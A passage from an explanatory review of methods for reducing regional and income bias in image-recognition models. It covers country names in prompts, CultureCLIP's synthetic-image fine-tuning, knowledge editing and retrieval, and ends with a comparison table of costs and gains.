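| Name of a high-income country | −2.1 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −5.6 |
| "From a poor country" or similar | +7.2 | −2.0 | −13.1 | −15.7 |
| "From a rich country" or similar | +2.9 | −1.5 | −8.1 | −6.6 |

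Translating prompts into the local language worsened results at every income level. For photographs from lower-income homes, local-language prompts did worse than English ones in 35 of 39 countries. Machine translation errors and the model's weaker performance in those languages probably both contributed.

Adding the name of a low-income country to the prompt improved search results for photographs from the poorest homes, but worsened them by more than twice as much for the richest. Averaged equally across the four income groups, the share of correct photographs found fell by nearly 10 percentage points. Nwatu and colleagues found a milder trade-off of the same kind with their function captions.

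Naming the wrong country in a prompt can make recognition much worse. Adding an African country's name lowered the result for images from poorer European homes by 19.9 points. It also lowered the result for images from better-off African homes by 5.4 points, even though the continent was right. The model seems to associate the names of African countries with poverty, so a name added to indicate location also implies low income.

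Some of the reported gains may also overstate improvements in object recognition. When the search text named the country where a photograph was taken, the share of lower-income photographs that a small CLIP model found rose from 25.4% to 45.0%. In Buettner's classification test, adding the country's name to the same small type of CLIP model gained only 1.5 points in Africa and 1.1 in Asia. The larger gain in the search test may come from matching the country more than the object. Suppose a collection has 300 photographs of toilets, five of which are among its 250 photographs from one country. A program that returned all 250 would find those five without recognising a toilet.

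These prompts are still useful for assembling a dataset. Adding a country's name helped the search find pit latrines that the ordinary text had missed. The search also lost tiled bathrooms, but that may not matter to someone collecting pictures of poor homes. Nwatu and colleagues recommend the method for balancing datasets in this way and warn against using it to favour one group in services that affect everyone.

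### Fine-tuning on synthetic pictures

Some regional objects have so few photographs online that better prompts won't help much. *CultureCLIP* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used artificial pictures instead. A chat model, Qwen2.5-VL, helped choose cultural objects and figures from around the world, paired each with a similar-looking one and wrote captions describing the visible differences. An image generator then drew the pictures. In one pair, a red thread distinguishes Yuelao, the Chinese god of love, from another elderly deity who has an alchemist's furnace.

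This produced about 100,000 such cards. In ordinary CLIP training, the wrong captions in a batch are mostly about unrelated things. The team also trained the model to score each picture higher with its own name and caption than with those of its look-alike. They trained it on four GPUs with LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Test | CLIP | CultureCLIP |
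|---|---|---|
| Choosing the object, 15 countries | 64.0% | 69.5% |
| Choosing the country | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Choosing between two similar concepts | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| COCO, matching captions and photographs | 65.4% | 66.3% |

The training pictures were synthetic and the tests use real photographs, so the gain can't come from matching the tests' photographic style. Results on general tests didn't get worse. But the first test turns Bhatia's photographs of regional objects into multiple-choice questions, and if Huang's team used all 591 photographs, the gain is about 32 more correct answers. The three wrong options come from the same country as the right one but can be quite different things, which makes some questions easy. The gain also depended on how the training balanced names against captions, and two other settings gained 1.9 and 3.1 points instead of 5.5.

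Huang and colleagues also report that simple fine-tuning, without look-alikes, reduced accuracy on the first test to 46.1%. They attribute the drop to the missing contrasts, but their other results suggest that the cause was the lack of LoRA. Training with LoRA on captions alone, with no look-alikes, reached 67.0%, while accuracy without LoRA stayed below 50%. Training all of CLIP's weights on a small cultural dataset appears to damage what the model had already learned.

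Some of the synthetic pictures are inaccurate. Three human judges gave the architecture and art pictures an average of 2.9 out of 5 for cultural accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL gave them about 4. An image generator trained on few pictures of clay stoves may draw them wrong, and fine-tuning would then teach CLIP the mistake. Removing the pictures that Qwen2.5-VL scored lowest raised accuracy on the first test by only 0.2 points. The team didn't report results by country or test the model on Dollar Street or GeoDE, so it is unclear whether the method narrows any regional gap.

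### Correcting chat models

Chat models may have a different problem, because their training text often describes objects that they can't recognise in pictures. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,216 images of 1,090 concepts, such as the nadaswaram, an Indian wind instrument. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 90.5 out of 100 for describing the concepts from their names but only 44.6 for recognising them in pictures. Larger models didn't close the gap. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3-VL tested, the description score rose by 21 points and the recognition score by less than 2.

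The team then tried knowledge editing, which changes a few of a model's weights, or adds a small memory, to correct a single error. This usually taught the model to recognise the object. But the edited model still couldn't reliably connect the picture with the facts it had learned from text, such as where people play the instrument. Performance also fell quickly as the team made more edits. Editing therefore suits a few known errors better than a long list of regional objects.

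Broader fine-tuning may cope better with long lists. According to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), the CultureVLM team fine-tuned chat models on 19,682 cultural concepts and improved their cultural understanding without harming general performance. *NormViz* (2026) reports large gains from synthetic pictures for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, but it tests whether models can judge if behaviour follows local norms, which is a different skill from naming objects.

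In retrieval, a program looks up related pictures or text and adds them to the question, leaving the model unchanged. In an example from *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025), a chat model misidentified a South Indian rice dish on its own but correctly answered "Chitranna" after the program found an entry for lemon rice. Across the team's tests, however, the added material helped some models and harmed others, depending on their size. *RAVENEA* (2025) describes this use of retrieval as underexplored. Retrieval also needs a library that includes the object, and a search that relies on CLIP-like vectors could miss the same unfamiliar objects that CLIP misses.

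### Costs and gains compared

The gains below are in percentage points. They come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable. A blank means the study didn't measure that result.

| Correction | What it requires | Gain for an under-served group | Loss elsewhere | Result on a differently collected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE photographs | 29,820 photographs, about $32,000 | Africa +24.0 | No region on GeoDE | Dollar Street +9, but 3 of 13 classes fell |
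| Photographs from similar countries | Existing photographs | | | |
| Country names and descriptions | A language model and each photograph's country | Africa +3.9 | Americas −0.4 | GeoNet, Asia +1.2 |
| Soft prompt with country knowledge | 16 photographs per class | Africa +3.3 over an ordinary soft prompt | None by continent on Dollar Street | |
| Low-income country's name in a search | A list of country names | Poorest homes +9.7 | Richest homes −22.5 | |
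| CultureCLIP | About 100,000 synthetic cards, four graphics cards | | None on ImageNet or COCO | Regional objects in real photographs +5.5 |

Better descriptions are the easiest correction to try for a developer who knows where the photographs come from, since they require no training and reduce accuracy elsewhere only slightly. Adding commissioned photographs is more useful if the developer can also test the result on photographs from another source. A developer could apply both corrections and CultureCLIP's fine-tuning to the same CLIP model, then score the results by income on Dollar Street and by region on GeoDE. This would show whether the gains add up or whether the methods mostly correct the same errors.
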